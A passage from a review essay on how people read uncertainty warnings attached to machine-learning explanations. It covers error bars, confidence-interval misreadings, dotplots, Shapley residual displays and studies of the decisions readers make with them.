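| Visual Fidelity, in words | 45.3% | 11.3% | 9.7% | 68.6% |
| Contrastiveness, as a number | 56.7% | 8.7% | 9.0% | 64.1% |
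| Contrastiveness, in words | 56.7% | 16.0% | 6.0% | 61.3% |
| Both, as numbers | 48.7% | 11.3% | 10.7% | 66.4% |
| Both, in words | 46.0% | 14.0% | 8.7% | 67.2% |
| The two multiplied, as one number | 45.3% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 70.2% |

The multiplied score raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by 15.4 points. Both measures matter because the random score, which carried no information, still reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points, almost two thirds as much as the real score.

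Participants made 150 judgments of wrong answers in each condition. The percentages imply that without a score, they accepted 91, rejected 44 and were unsure about 15. With the random score, they accepted 76, rejected 50 and were unsure about 24. With the multiplied score, they accepted 68, rejected 69 and were unsure about 13. The random score led participants to accept fewer wrong answers, mostly by making them unsure, and it also led them to reject more right answers. The multiplied score helped them identify the wrong ones. Researchers who measured only over-reliance could easily conclude that a warning had informed people when it had only made them hesitant.

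People did better with a description than with the number for Visual Fidelity, but worse for Contrastiveness. The Visual Fidelity description listed up to two details that the checking model had confirmed and up to two that it had not. The Contrastiveness description named other answers that the explanation also supported. No description led to higher accuracy than the multiplied score on these questions. On VizWiz, a set of questions that blind and low-vision people asked about their own photos, accuracy was 59.4 per cent without a score, 64.7 per cent with the Visual Fidelity number and 69.1 per cent with its description. Each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

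### People used the number and ignored its name

He and colleagues also showed participants the same numbers under different labels. Accuracy was 70.2 per cent when the multiplied score was labelled as general confidence in the explanation, 67.5 per cent when it was labelled as confidence that the explanation described the image correctly, and 68.5 per cent when it was labelled as confidence that the explanation ruled out the other choices. The researchers conclude that the numbers, not the labels, influence people's behaviour.

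This is useful to a designer who only wants better decisions, but it doesn't show that people understood the scores. A low score for image details means the explanation mentions things the checking model could not find in the picture. A low score for ruling out alternatives means the explanation would fit other answers equally well. People who understood this difference might have reacted differently to the two labels, but participants seem to have used every score as a rough probability that the answer was right.

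That shortcut worked because the scores tended to be higher for right answers. It would fail with a Shapley residual, which can be high even when the model is accurate. Whether the shortcut looks like skill or misreading could therefore depend on which measure a study uses.

The scores helped most when they tracked the model's accuracy closely. He et al. measured this with calibration error, the average gap between a score and the share of answers with that score that were correct. With the label held constant, calibration error accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in participants' accuracy, although the comparison covered only four kinds of score.

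A follow-up study asked people to judge each answer three times: first without an explanation, then with one, and finally with a score as well. On A-OKVQA, adding the score reduced the share of "unsure" judgments from 17–38 per cent to 4–10 per cent. Accuracy among those who decided rose by 9 points when both scores appeared as numbers and by 7 points when both appeared in words. In the other five conditions, it changed by less than 4 points. Scores may therefore make people more willing to commit to a judgment without always making them more accurate. But the design exaggerates this effect because participants could earn a bonus only in the final stage, and no group answered a third time without a score.

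### When the score points the wrong way

A warning can also mislead people who read it as intended. When GPT-4o answered the VizWiz questions, its right answers had multiplied scores that averaged 0.08 lower than those of its wrong answers, though the difference was not statistically significant. Someone who trusted the answers with high scores would have done slightly worse than someone who chose at random.

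The main cause seems to have been the data set's list of accepted answers. For a photo of a city, the list contained answers such as "tall buildings", so GPT-4o's answer "downtown Toronto" counted as wrong, although a bank logo in the picture supported it. An expert checked 20 of GPT-4o's supposedly wrong answers with Visual Fidelity above 0.9 and found that 12 were valid, so the scores may have been better than they appeared. Participants in the main study did not encounter this problem because they saw only LLaVA's answers.

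MMMU-Pro, a harder set of questions from many academic disciplines, is a clearer example. When LLaVA answered these questions, Visual Fidelity had a calibration error of 0.56, meaning the score differed from the share of right answers by 56 percentage points on average. Visual Fidelity concerns only the description, and an explanation can describe a diagram correctly but draw the wrong conclusion from it. A user who understood this would not be misled, but the experiment with the labels suggests that many users would miss it. The multiplied score had a calibration error of 0.14 on the same questions.

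The study measured participants' decisions but not their comprehension. The participants were lay people standing in for users who cannot see the image. He and colleagues call for extensive testing with blind and low-vision people, and acknowledge that users might rely too heavily on the scores themselves.

### Practitioners whose explanations disagree

Practitioners often get an unintended warning when two tools explain the same prediction differently. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies who all used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed.

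When judging whether two explanations disagreed, 21 practitioners looked at whether they named the same top features, 19 at whether those features affected the prediction in the same direction, and 18 at whether they came in the same order. All but one said that attribution values were not directly comparable across methods. They were right, but the difference between methods that makes the values incomparable also affects order and direction, which most of them still expected to match.

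When two explanation methods disagree, one explanation may be wrong, or the methods may only measure different things. In the one-feature model 2 − (x − 1)², the Shapley value at x = 1 is +2, while a gradient-based method gives 0 because the output is at its peak. Both numbers are right, because the Shapley value compares the output with the average, while the gradient measures how the output responds to a very small change in x.

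One interviewee described two explanations for the same loan denial, one in which a bankruptcy contributed to the denial and another in which it counted against the denial. The interviewee concluded that the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not with the second. If the first explanation describes the model correctly, it is a fair reason to find the model sensible. But the prediction is the same in both cases, and an explanation can sound sensible without being accurate.

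Krishna and colleagues then ran an online study with 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, of whom 20 had used explanation methods in their work. Each saw five pairs of explanations for a neural network trained on the COMPAS data. The researchers chose pairs with different levels of agreement and told participants to assume the prediction was correct. Participants said how much the two explanations agreed and, if they saw any disagreement, whether they would rely on the first, the second or neither. They could also answer "it depends".

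Participants' choices varied widely, but they clearly favoured some methods. When explanations disagreed, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7 per cent of the time it appeared, but chose Gradient × Input, which multiplies each feature's value by its gradient, only 7.0 per cent of the time it appeared. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recently it was published. For another third, they said one explanation fitted their intuition better, and for 23 per cent, they said LIME or SHAP suited tabular data.

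Choosing an explanation by intuition is risky if the explanation is supposed to reveal faults in the model. An explanation that shows a model relying on race or age may look wrong because the model is unfair, and an analyst who discards it for looking wrong loses evidence of the unfairness. One participant, however, treated an explanation that gave weight only to age and race as a possible sign of biased data.

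Fourteen participants said they encountered such disagreements at work. Seven settled them with personal rules, such as preferring the method that was easiest to implement or had the best documentation, and five described no way of resolving them. The paper's headline figure, that 86 per cent of responses relied on arbitrary rules or offered no solution, therefore represents 12 of 14 people.

Of the studies described here, this one has the most relevant participants, but it measured which explanation they preferred, not whether they understood what the disagreement meant. The researchers displayed no interval, score or written warning, and a participant who answered "it depends" might have understood the methods best. Only two of the fourteen participants suggested comparing the explanations with a measure such as fidelity, and that comparison would have helped only if they knew how the software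 had altered the copies.

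## Choosing how to display the warning

A designer warning practitioners about an explanation has to decide what form the warning takes, whether it applies to each bar or to the whole chart, and whether it is always visible. In the invented house's chart, the area bar was +60,000 euros, with an interval from 45,000 to 75,000. That interval could appear in any of six forms.

| Form | Example | What the reader still has to find out |
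|---|---|---|
| Number | +60 ± 15 | What causes the uncertainty, and what the ± covers |
| Error bar | A thin line from 45 to 75 | The same, and whether the ends are less likely than the middle |
| Distribution | A curve or a row of dots over the same range | What causes the uncertainty |
| Category | "Uncertain" | How uncertain, and where the cut-off lies |
| Colour | A paler bar | The same, and what paleness stands for |
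| Sentence | "With many more altered copies, this bar would probably settle between 45 and 75." | Little, but it takes the longest to read |

Most of the evidence about these display formats comes from studies of ordinary statistical results, such as sample averages. It applies to explanations only by analogy, because an attribution value describes a model rather than a population. The analogy is reasonably close for an attribution interval and much weaker for a Shapley residual.

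### Error bars with several meanings

Error bars can stand for different quantities. In *Error bars in experimental biology*, Cumming, Fidler and Vaux distinguish descriptive error bars, which show how widely the data are spread, from inferential ones, which help readers compare groups. In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) cite a count of error bars in the 2012 volume of *Nature Methods*. Of those bars, 49 per cent showed a standard error, which measures how precisely an average is known, and 42 per cent showed a standard deviation, which measures how much individual cases vary. For 5 per cent, the article did not specify the quantity.

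Researchers who publish charts with error bars have trouble reading them. Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005), in *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, invited researchers who had published articles in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medicine to a website that displayed two averages with error bars. The 473 respondents moved the averages until they judged the difference to be just statistically significant. Many had severe misconceptions about how error bars relate to significance. They did not adequately distinguish confidence intervals from standard errors and overlooked the importance of whether the two averages were independent.

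Someone who ranks features by their attribution intervals faces the same problem. Suppose area has an attribution of 60 ± 8 and district has one of 48 ± 8, in thousands of euros. The ranges overlap, so a reader may conclude that either feature could matter more. If the two errors are independent, the margin on the difference is √(8² + 8²), or about 11.3. The difference is 12, so area probably has the larger value. But an explanation method may overstate one feature's attribution by as much as it understates the other's. The margin on the difference is then 16, and the order is unclear. The reader can't tell from the printed ranges which case applies.

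People also overestimate how often a repeated result will fall inside the first result's interval. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) describes a belief that about 95 per cent of future averages will fall inside a 95 per cent confidence interval. The figure is closer to 83 per cent, because the later average varies too and the first interval does not allow for that. By the same arithmetic, a second run of BayesSHAP with the same number of altered copies would put its bar inside the first run's interval about 83 per cent of the time. An analyst who expected 95 per cent might wrongly conclude that the software was faulty.

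### The dispute over confidence intervals

According to *A Cross-Sectional Analysis of Students' Intuitions When Interpreting CIs*, *Psychological Science* has required confidence intervals since 2014, partly because reformers considered them easier to interpret than significance tests. *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people interpret them correctly. The researchers told psychologists and psychology students that a professor had reported a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.4 for an average, and asked which of six statements followed, although the researchers thought none did.

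| Group | Number of people | False statements accepted, out of 6 | Rejected all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year students | 442 | 3.51 | 2% |
| Master's students | 34 | 3.24 | 0% |
| Researchers | 118 | 3.45 | 3% |

One of the statements, accepted by 59 per cent of the researchers, was that the true average has a 95 per cent probability of lying between 0.1 and 0.4. In the theory behind confidence intervals, the 95 per cent means that if researchers repeated the study many times, 95 per cent of the resulting intervals would contain the true average. It does not give a probability for the one interval they have. Researchers' self-rated experience with statistics had almost no correlation with their scores (0.04).

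Miller and Ulrich objected that respondents might have used "probability" in another legitimate sense. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) replied in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals* that the problem is more fundamental than word choice. One interval belongs to many groups of intervals, which contain the true value at different rates. For samples of ten, the standard procedure produces an interval containing the true value 95 per cent of the time overall, but 99.8 per cent when the sample's standard deviation is 1.4 times the true one.

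They also checked the answers for signs of the alternative reading, which should have led respondents to accept the first five statements and reject the sixth. Only 7 of the 151 respondents beyond the first year gave this pattern of answers. Of those who accepted that there is a 95 per cent probability that the average lies between 0.1 and 0.4, only 51 per cent accepted that there is at least a 95 per cent probability that it is above zero, although the first claim implies the second.

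García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, criticised the questionnaire. It contained no correct statement and no "don't know" option, so it could not distinguish people who held a false belief from people who were guessing. The researchers' scores support this criticism because they are close to what guessing would produce. A group that answered by tossing coins would accept three of the six statements on average, and 1.6 per cent of the group would reject all six.

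García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana repeated the study with 313 first-year and 158 master's students in Madrid, adding two statements that they considered correct. They also asked the master's students which items they would rather have left unanswered. First-year students accepted the correct and incorrect statements at the same rate. Master's students accepted the correct ones more readily, especially once the researchers excluded answers to the items those students would have skipped. One of the added statements was that the claim "The true mean lies between 0.1 and 0.4" is true with a probability of 0.95. But Lytsy and colleagues point out that other statisticians dispute this statement for the same reason as the original one.

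The reply by Morey and colleagues makes it unlikely that many respondents held a coherent alternative view, but it doesn't show that they shared a particular false one. Ignorance explains the pattern at least as well. Later replications don't settle which explanation is right. Lytsy and colleagues report two Chinese studies, with 362 and 1,479 participants, in which roughly nine in ten accepted at least one false statement, but about 98 per cent of people would do so if they answered by tossing a coin.

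The review covers 55 studies published between 1963 and 2024, with more than 15,000 students, researchers and professionals. The studies differed too much to combine, but misinterpretations were common in all the groups, and the reviewers saw no obvious decline over time. Training in statistics therefore does not seem to guarantee that a data scientist will read an attribution interval correctly.

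The disputed statement may be right for some explanations. BayesLIME computes a Bayesian interval, which gives the probability that the bar's long-run value lies within it, if the method's assumptions hold. A designer who copied the 2014 statements into a quiz about BayesLIME would mark correct answers as errors.

### Narrow ranges and exaggerated effects

Even a correct and clearly labelled range can mislead readers if it describes a different quantity from the one they need. Hofman and colleagues asked people to imagine a contest in which the player who slides a boulder farther wins 250 "Ice Dollars". Participants could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, compared with 100 metres for the standard one. But individual slides varied so much that the special boulder would win only 57 per cent of the time.

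All participants saw a chart based on the same 1,000 slides of each boulder. Some saw error bars showing a 95 per cent confidence interval for the average, about ±1 metre, while others saw a 95 per cent prediction interval, the range that contains most individual slides, of ±30 metres. The researchers recruited 2,400 people on Mechanical Turk, removed 49 who had already taken part in a pilot, and analysed the 1,743 who passed an attention check.

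| What participants saw | Average offer for the special boulder | Estimated chance of winning with it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval | 80 | 86% |
| Prediction interval | 50 | 67% |
| Correct answer | 17.5 | 57% |

The two groups' estimated chances differed by 1.29 standard deviations, which is very large, and their offers differed by 0.57. Both groups overestimated the special boulder, but the group that saw the narrow bars treated a win as almost certain.

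Some participants saw a caption that described both kinds of interval. With the caption, the gap in offers shrank from 30 Ice Dollars to 18, and the effect on estimated chances fell to 0.40 standard deviations. The caption did not fully make up for the choice of chart, which is a reason not to rely on a caption to correct a misleading warning.

A second experiment, with 1,830 people in the analysis, tried two alternatives. One kept the narrow confidence interval but drew it on an axis long enough to show individual slides, which reduced the average offer from 88 to 70. The other, a hypothetical outcome plot, was an animation in which each frame showed one random slide of each boulder. The average offer with this plot was 49, about the same as the 52 for the prediction interval. When the researchers asked participants to draw the slides they expected, those who had seen confidence intervals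 drew distributions with a standard deviation of about 11 metres, compared with the true 15.3.

All the participants were lay people. Hofman and colleagues suspect that scientists make the same mistake, but did not test them.

Madaan and colleagues give two figures for LIME, one for a single run and one for the average of 100 runs, which present a similar choice. Charting the narrower figure, for the average, would probably make a single run look more dependable than it is. Animation could also help readers compare features. If each frame redrew all the bars from one plausible set of attribution values, readers could see how often area ranked above district, as well as any trade-off between the two. Nobody appears to have tested animation on explanations.

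An error bar on top of an attribution bar can also mislead readers, who tend to judge values inside the coloured bar as more likely than equally distant values beyond its end. Someone looking at 60 ± 15 might therefore consider 50 more likely than 70. Hofman and colleagues avoided bar charts because of this "within-the-bar bias". Showing the estimate as a point with a line through it avoids this bias.

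### Dots that readers can count

A quantile dotplot divides a probability distribution into equal shares and draws one dot for each. With 20 dots, each stands for a 5 per cent chance. Readers can count dots instead of judging the size of a region. In the house example, if the distribution is bell-shaped, an estate agent checking whether the bar for area would stay above 50,000 euros would see 18 of the 20 dots above that value.

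Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016), in *When(ish) is My Bus?*, designed the dotplot format to show bus arrival times on small screens. In a controlled experiment, people's probability estimates were about 1.15 times as variable with density plots, which draw the distribution as a smooth curve, as with dotplots. The improvement is modest and concerns how well people read probabilities.

In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) then examined decisions by having participants choose when to catch a bus, with a financial incentive to choose well. With dotplots, the quality of a person's decisions had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across trials, 4 points less than in the control group (95 per cent interval: 2 to 6). Cumulative distribution plots, which show the chance that the bus has arrived by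 each time, did nearly as well. Both worked better than written statements of uncertainty, whose effect depended on which probability the researchers stated.

Bus passengers can use the distribution because missing a bus and waiting for it have different consequences. An analyst reading an attribution interval often has no comparable decision to make. The dots would show more of the uncertainty than a ± sign, but the analyst would still need a label to know whether the uncertainty came from the altered copies, the training data or error in a thermometer reading.

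### Ranges that offer a choice

Some explanations contain ranges that do not express uncertainty. A counterfactual describes a change that would alter the model's output. It usually gives one value for each feature, but an interval counterfactual gives a range. For example, the estimate might fall by 50,000 euros for any combination of a floor area between 90 and 100 square metres and a garden between 20 and 30 square metres.

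A wide range means that many changes would have the same result. A reader might mistake it for a wide attribution interval, which means that the software has estimated the bar's length less precisely.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested interval counterfactuals with 236 people recruited on Mechanical Turk. Participants estimated Dutch house prices with the help of a model. The researchers randomly assigned them to no explanation, SHAP values, single-value counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals, displayed as sentences, tables or pictures. The designers had set the width of the intervals at a tenth of each feature's full scale, so the width did not measure any uncertainty. The technical term for the region these intervals cover is "uncertainty set", which adds to the risk of confusion.

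Participants who saw interval counterfactuals gave estimates closer to the true price than participants who saw no explanation, by about 0.16 standard deviations on a transformed scale. The other two types of explanation produced no significant improvement. The differences between the explanation types were not statistically significant, although the abstract claims that interval explanations are superior. The interval group was also no better at predicting the model's estimates for new houses.

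When participants could choose between the model's estimate and their own, the interval group chose the model's significantly more often than the group without explanations did. This difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features. Participants tended to make larger errors on their own, so relying more on the model was often sensible here. But the researchers did not ask what the ranges meant, so the results don't show that participants understood them. The results also don't support adding ranges to attribution values, where a range means something else.

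### What carries over to a residual

A designer should not draw a Shapley residual as an error bar, a density curve or a quantile dotplot, because it is not a probability range. Findings about overlap and repeated samples don't apply to it either. But the studies do suggest some ways its display could go wrong.

Readers bring everyday or professional meanings to the words in a warning. Morey and colleagues note that users wrongly give "confidence" its ordinary sense. Data scientists could similarly misread "residual", because in regression it means the amount by which a model's prediction misses the true value. "Depends on other features" avoids that association and is correct for both versions of SHAP, whereas "interacts with other features" is safe only for interventional SHAP.

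A precise average can also distract people from the variation around it, as it did with the boulders. For x₂ in the model x₁ + 2x₂x₃, software that sampled enough orders could display a bar of 1.00 ± 0.02, even though x₂ adds either 0 or 2 in any one order. If a designer shows only the interval, readers have good reason to trust the average but can't tell that the individual contributions vary so much.

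Countable marks might work here, but each dot would stand for one order in which the features enter the calculation, with three dots at 0 and three at 2. Readers would see at once that the bar sits where there are no dots. They might also conclude that x₂ has a 50 per cent chance of adding nothing, which is wrong because the orders are part of the calculation and not possible events. With ten features, the chart would have to group more than 3.6 million orders.

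### Which bar, and above what threshold

Where a warning should go often depends on the quantity it reports. LIME fits one linear model to the whole case, so its fidelity score belongs at the top of the chart. A residual applies to a feature, so its warning belongs on that feature's bar. In the house example, area and district interact but age does not, so a single warning for the whole explanation would wrongly cast doubt on the age bar. A line joining the area and district bars would be more informative than two separate marks because it would also show that they interact with each other.

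Ranges beside the bars gave Wang and colleagues' wine inspectors more to read and slowed them by about a fifth, so a designer may prefer to show warnings only above a threshold. But people tend to treat thresholds as boundaries between kinds of result. Lytsy and colleagues describe experiments by McShane and colleagues in which researchers drew different conclusions about the same observed data depending on whether the p-value was below the conventional cut-off. Lytsy and colleagues add that some of those answers may have been defensible, because the data came from an implied randomised experiment. In another study they cite, students told only whether a result was "significant" assumed a large effect if it was and a negligible one if it was not. Someone who sees "high" beside a bar could similarly take it to describe the feature's importance.

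Continuous displays do not necessarily prevent abrupt changes in readers' confidence around the cut-off. In a study of 66 doctoral students, these changes were more frequent with confidence intervals than with significance tests, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

A threshold on residuals can also flag one feature in an interaction but not its partner. If the software divides by each feature's own partial gradient, the scaled residual is 0.22 for area and 0.32 for the district, although both come from the same interaction. A threshold of 0.3 would flag only the district, and a reader might conclude that area acts independently. An unmarked bar is ambiguous because the residual may be zero, below the threshold or not computed. With only a few features, it is safer to show the result for every bar, including the zeros. A chart with fifty features may need a threshold, which it should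 state, and it should mark all the partners in an interaction together.

### Three drafts for a bar of 1

The bar for x₂ is 1, and its scaled residual, which is divided by the feature's own partial gradient, is 0.5. The drafts below assume interventional SHAP. The last two columns are predictions because no experiment has compared these displays.

| Form | Draft | Likely to convey | Likely misreading |
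|---|---|---|---|
| Number | x₂: 1 (dependence on other features: 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 0.82) | The bar has a property that the reader can compare across features | The bar could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, or is half reliable |
| Icon | Two linked rings beside x₂ and x₃, and none beside x₁ | x₂ and x₃ have something to do with each other | The two features are correlated in the data |
| Sentence | "This bar is an average. x₂ adds 0 when x₃ is unknown and 2 when x₃ is known, because the model combines them." | Why the bar is 1, and what the average hides | x₂ matters only if somebody has recorded x₃ |

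Showing the residual as a number takes the least space and lets an analyst sort a thousand cases by residual. Readers also need to see the scale, because the maximum is not 1 and changes with the divisor. Even with the scale, they can't tell from the number what to check.

The icon identifies the partner, which the number does not. A warning triangle would be more familiar than linked rings, but it would probably suggest that something had gone wrong, and readers might think the problem was with the prediction. Colour alone would be worse, because SHAP's standard charts already use red and blue for positive and negative values, and a red mark for a high residual could look like part of the bar.

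The warning sentence comes closest to the answer key. It needs more information than the scaled residual provides, but software that has computed an exact residual already has the output for every group of features, so it can fill in the 0, the 2 and the partner's name. Words are not always better than numbers, as He and colleagues found with their two scores, and a sentence on each of twelve bars would be tedious to read. Linked rings that open the sentence would keep the chart short, but busy readers might never open the sentence.

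The phrase "when x₃ is unknown" may still confuse practitioners, because it refers to a step in SHAP's calculation, not to a missing value in the records. A designer could instead describe the model's behavior with "If x₃ were 0 instead of 1, changing x₂ would make no difference to the output." This statement is true of this model and easier to act on, but it covers only one other value of x₃, and the software would have to run the model at that value to verify it.

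## How a misread warning changes a decision

Misreading a mark or a ± sign does no harm until a practitioner acts on the misreading. They may then make a real-world change that a bar does not support, drop a feature because its bar is near zero, discount a sound explanation, or take the absence of a warning as approval. Researchers have observed parts of how some of these errors happen, mostly with plain charts, but no study described here has traced a misread explanation warning through to a harmful decision.

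### Four routes from a misreading to harm

Suppose an agronomist uses a model that estimates the wheat yield of a field. In this model, adding nitrogen fertiliser raises the estimated yield until the field receives 150 kilograms per hectare, and adding more makes no difference. One field already receives 150 kilograms, which is more than average, so its nitrogen bar is +0.8 tonnes. The software adds an interval of ±0.1 from BayesSHAP, which means only that sampling more altered copies of the field's data would hardly change the bar. The agronomist takes the narrow interval as proof that more nitrogen would raise the yield and advises the farmer to buy more. The farmer then spends money on fertiliser that does not raise the model's estimate.

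Most participants in the quiz by Collaris and colleagues made a similar mistake with plain charts. People may keep reading bars this way because it sometimes works. In *Why not both?*, Papantonis and Belle (2025) showed some participants SHAP charts for 28 people's profiles, along with each feature's average importance, and then asked which changes to a profile would alter the model's prediction. These participants did significantly better than those who had seen only predictions. They had probably learned which features usually matter to the model, but that knowledge would not have helped the agronomist with a field already at the limit.

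A near-zero bar can lead someone to discard a feature that matters, such as the light level in the office model. Suppose a bank's fraud model treats a card payment in Spain as suspicious, but as reassuring if the cardholder had booked a flight there for that week. For a cardholder who had booked, the two effects cancel, so the country's bar is zero, with a high residual beside it. An analyst who takes the residual for a margin of error concludes that the country has no clear effect and removes it from the next version of the model. The new model can no longer distinguish the cardholder's holiday purchase in Spain from a thief's purchase at home while the cardholder is away.

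So far, this route has been argued for but not tested. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) came close to testing it in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*. They asked 57 people, mainly graduate and doctoral students, to judge a model's predictions about pupils' mathematics results, with SHAP bars for some pupils and without them for others. They then compared the features people mentioned in their written reasons. Large bars drew attention to features. For one pupil, 8 of 27 people who saw the bars mentioned the entry for higher education, compared with 1 of 17 who did not. The researchers found no case in which the bars led people to overlook a feature. But they inspected only words whose frequency differed by more than 20 percentage points, so they could not have detected a drop in any feature that fewer than a fifth of people mentioned without the bars. Participants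 also did not have to decide which features a model should keep.

Readers can also discount a sound explanation. For example, a loan officer might see, beside the bar for missed payments, a warning that the contribution of missed payments depends on other features. The model counts missed payments more heavily when an applicant has large debts, which is sensible. If the officer takes the warning to mean that the software has made an error, they might ignore the missed payments and approve a loan that the applicant cannot repay.

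Some evidence shows people discounting a model's output, though not because of a mark like this one. In an earlier experiment by Weerts and colleagues, students wrote group reports on how they had judged a model's income predictions. When the bars looked counter-intuitive, the groups typically "adjusted" the model's confidence score. One group thought a probability was too low because a capital gain had reduced it. The software had computed the bars exactly, so the capital gain had in fact lowered the score, and the students were right to adjust it only if the model was wrong about capital gains. The random score in the study by He and colleagues is closer to a misread warning, since people who saw it rejected slightly more correct answers.

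A reader may take a missing warning as approval. A recruiter's software displays a warning only when LIME's intervals are wide. LIME used 20,000 altered copies of one applicant's data, so the intervals are narrow and no warning appears. The recruiter assumes that the software has checked the explanation and tells the applicant that a career break cost her the interview. But LIME's linear model fits badly for this applicant, and the break had almost no effect on her score.

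The nearest evidence comes from *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions* (Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2023). Participants saw a prediction and its explanation, with no confidence figure, and judged how confident the model was. For images, they answered "very confident" in 84 per cent of cases when the model was certain and 78 per cent when it was not. For texts, the figures were 86 and 78 per cent. People seem to assume that a model is confident unless told otherwise. But the question was about the prediction, and the display never carried warnings, so participants had no reason to notice that one was missing.

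### The cost of a misread warning

A small calculation shows how a warning can do more harm than good. Suppose that 20 of 100 explanations are misleading, and that acting on a misleading one leads to a mistake with a loss of 10 units. Checking any explanation means a loss of 1 unit, whether or not the check finds a problem.

| What readers check | Misleading explanations acted on | Checks | Total cost |
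|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because there is no warning | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 80% of the misleading and 10% of the sound | 4 | 24 | 64 |
| 10% of the misleading and 40% of the sound | 18 | 34 | 214 |
| Half of each, at random | 10 | 50 | 150 |
| Everything | 0 | 100 | 100 |

In general, if readers check a share m of the misleading explanations and a share s of the sound ones, the cost is

200 − 180m + 80s

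Checking a misleading explanation prevents a loss of 10 but uses 1, so it saves 9, while checking a sound one wastes 1. A warning is therefore better than none if s is less than 2.25 times m.

A Shapley residual could easily produce the seemingly perverse result in the row with a cost of 214. If most misleading bars are like the one for nitrogen, where the effect levels off without any interaction, their residuals will be low. Readers who check only when the residual is high will then examine many sound explanations and miss the misleading ones.

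The last two rows show that 200 is too easy a target. A meaningless warning that makes people check half the explanations reduces the cost to 150, and a rule to check them all reduces it to 100 without any warning.

The result also depends on how common misleading explanations are. If only 5 in 100 are misleading, having no warning costs 50, the misread warning costs about 84, and checking everything still costs 100.

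The calculation assumes that a check always finds the fault and prevents the loss, that readers act on every explanation they do not check, and that acting on a sound explanation costs nothing. It may understate the cost of misreading the warning. If readers reject the 32 sound explanations instead of checking them, and each rejection costs 3, the total rises from 214 to 278. The calculation also treats the number of misleading explanations as fixed, although the nitrogen chart misleads only readers who mistake the bar for a forecast.

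### Explanations of doubtful predictions

Three studies measured what people decide when they see explanations of predictions that may be doubtful. Papantonis and Belle recruited 112 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk to predict whether a person earned more than 100,000 dollars a year. Participants answered alone, saw the model's output and then gave a final answer. The researchers randomly assigned them to four displays, each of which added something to the one before:

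- the model's prediction
- the probability that the model assigned to it
- a figure for the model's reliability in each income class
- SHAP charts for this person and for the model as a whole.

The model was right in 75 per cent of the test cases, and participants did about as well on their own. Every group that saw the model's probability did significantly better than 75 per cent, but adding SHAP charts brought no further gain. Most of the improvement came when a participant was unsure and the model was confident. When both were confident, accuracy tended to fall slightly after participants saw the model's output, though the fall was significant only in the group with SHAP charts. The charts did improve understanding, since 64 per cent of the group that saw them could name the most influential feature for a given person and nobody in the other groups could. But that group was no better at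 spotting wrong predictions.

The reliability figures may have misled people. The paper defines them as recall, the share of people in a class whom the model assigns to that class, but also describes them as the model's success rate when it predicts the class, which is a different quantity. Recall for lower earners was 91 per cent. Suppose recall for higher earners was 50 per cent and the model classifies 100 people from each group. It predicts "lower" 141 times and is right 91 times, or 65 per cent. It predicts "higher" 59 times and is right 50 times, or 85 per cent. Its "higher" predictions are therefore more reliable, even though higher earners have the worse recall.

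When participants were unsure and the model was confident, those who saw the reliability figures switched to the model's answer 89 per cent of the time when it predicted "lower", but only 41 per cent when it predicted "higher". Among those who saw only the probability, the rates were 60 and 57 per cent. Participants may have followed the weaker "lower" predictions and resisted the stronger "higher" ones because they mistook recall for a success rate. This explanation is tentative because the researchers did not test the differences for significance, and the actual cases may have differed from the example.

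Cau and colleagues varied the model's uncertainty without displaying it. They had 659 people each classify one handwritten digit and 665 others each judge the sentiment of one review. Participants saw the model's prediction with no explanation, with similar examples, with highlights on the parts that mattered most, or with reasons given as sentences or weighted words. When the model was uncertain about a review, every type of explanation made people more likely to agree with it, and highlights multiplied the odds of agreement by about five. When the model was certain, highlights made agreement less likely. The same reversal occurred with the digits.

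A designer would want the opposite result, but agreeing with an uncertain model was not necessarily a mistake here, because the researchers had balanced the cases so that the model was right equally often whether it was certain or not. Recognising the model's uncertainty would therefore not have helped participants. Each type of explanation for the digits also had only eight images of its own, so the effect of an unusual image could be mistaken for an effect of the explanation.

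*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations that name the sources of a model's uncertainty. In the study, 208 people assessed a language model's verdicts on eight claims, half of which the model had judged wrongly. For each claim, they could use the verdict or do more research, a choice similar to acting or checking. Everyone saw a certainty percentage and could open two documents the model had used as evidence. One group read which passages had raised or lowered the model's certainty, another read the reasons for the verdict, and a control group read only a restatement of the verdict and the percentage.

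| Explanation | Wrong verdicts used | Right verdicts used | Cost by the formula above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources of uncertainty | 32% | 71% | 101 |
| Reasons for the verdict | 39% | 76% | 110 |
| None | 36% | 73% | 106 |

The type of explanation did not significantly affect how often people used the verdicts. The last column applies the same invented costs, counting a wrong verdict as a misleading explanation. By that measure, no group did better than checking everything, which costs 100, though people might check less often if fewer verdicts were wrong.

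The percentage affected decisions, as participants used 63 per cent of the verdicts with high certainty and 47 per cent of those with low certainty. Explanations also made participants less likely to open all the evidence. In the control group, 83 per cent did so, compared with 55 per cent of those who read about sources of uncertainty and 57 per cent of those who read reasons for the verdict. Some participants found the uncertainty explanations contradictory and confusing.

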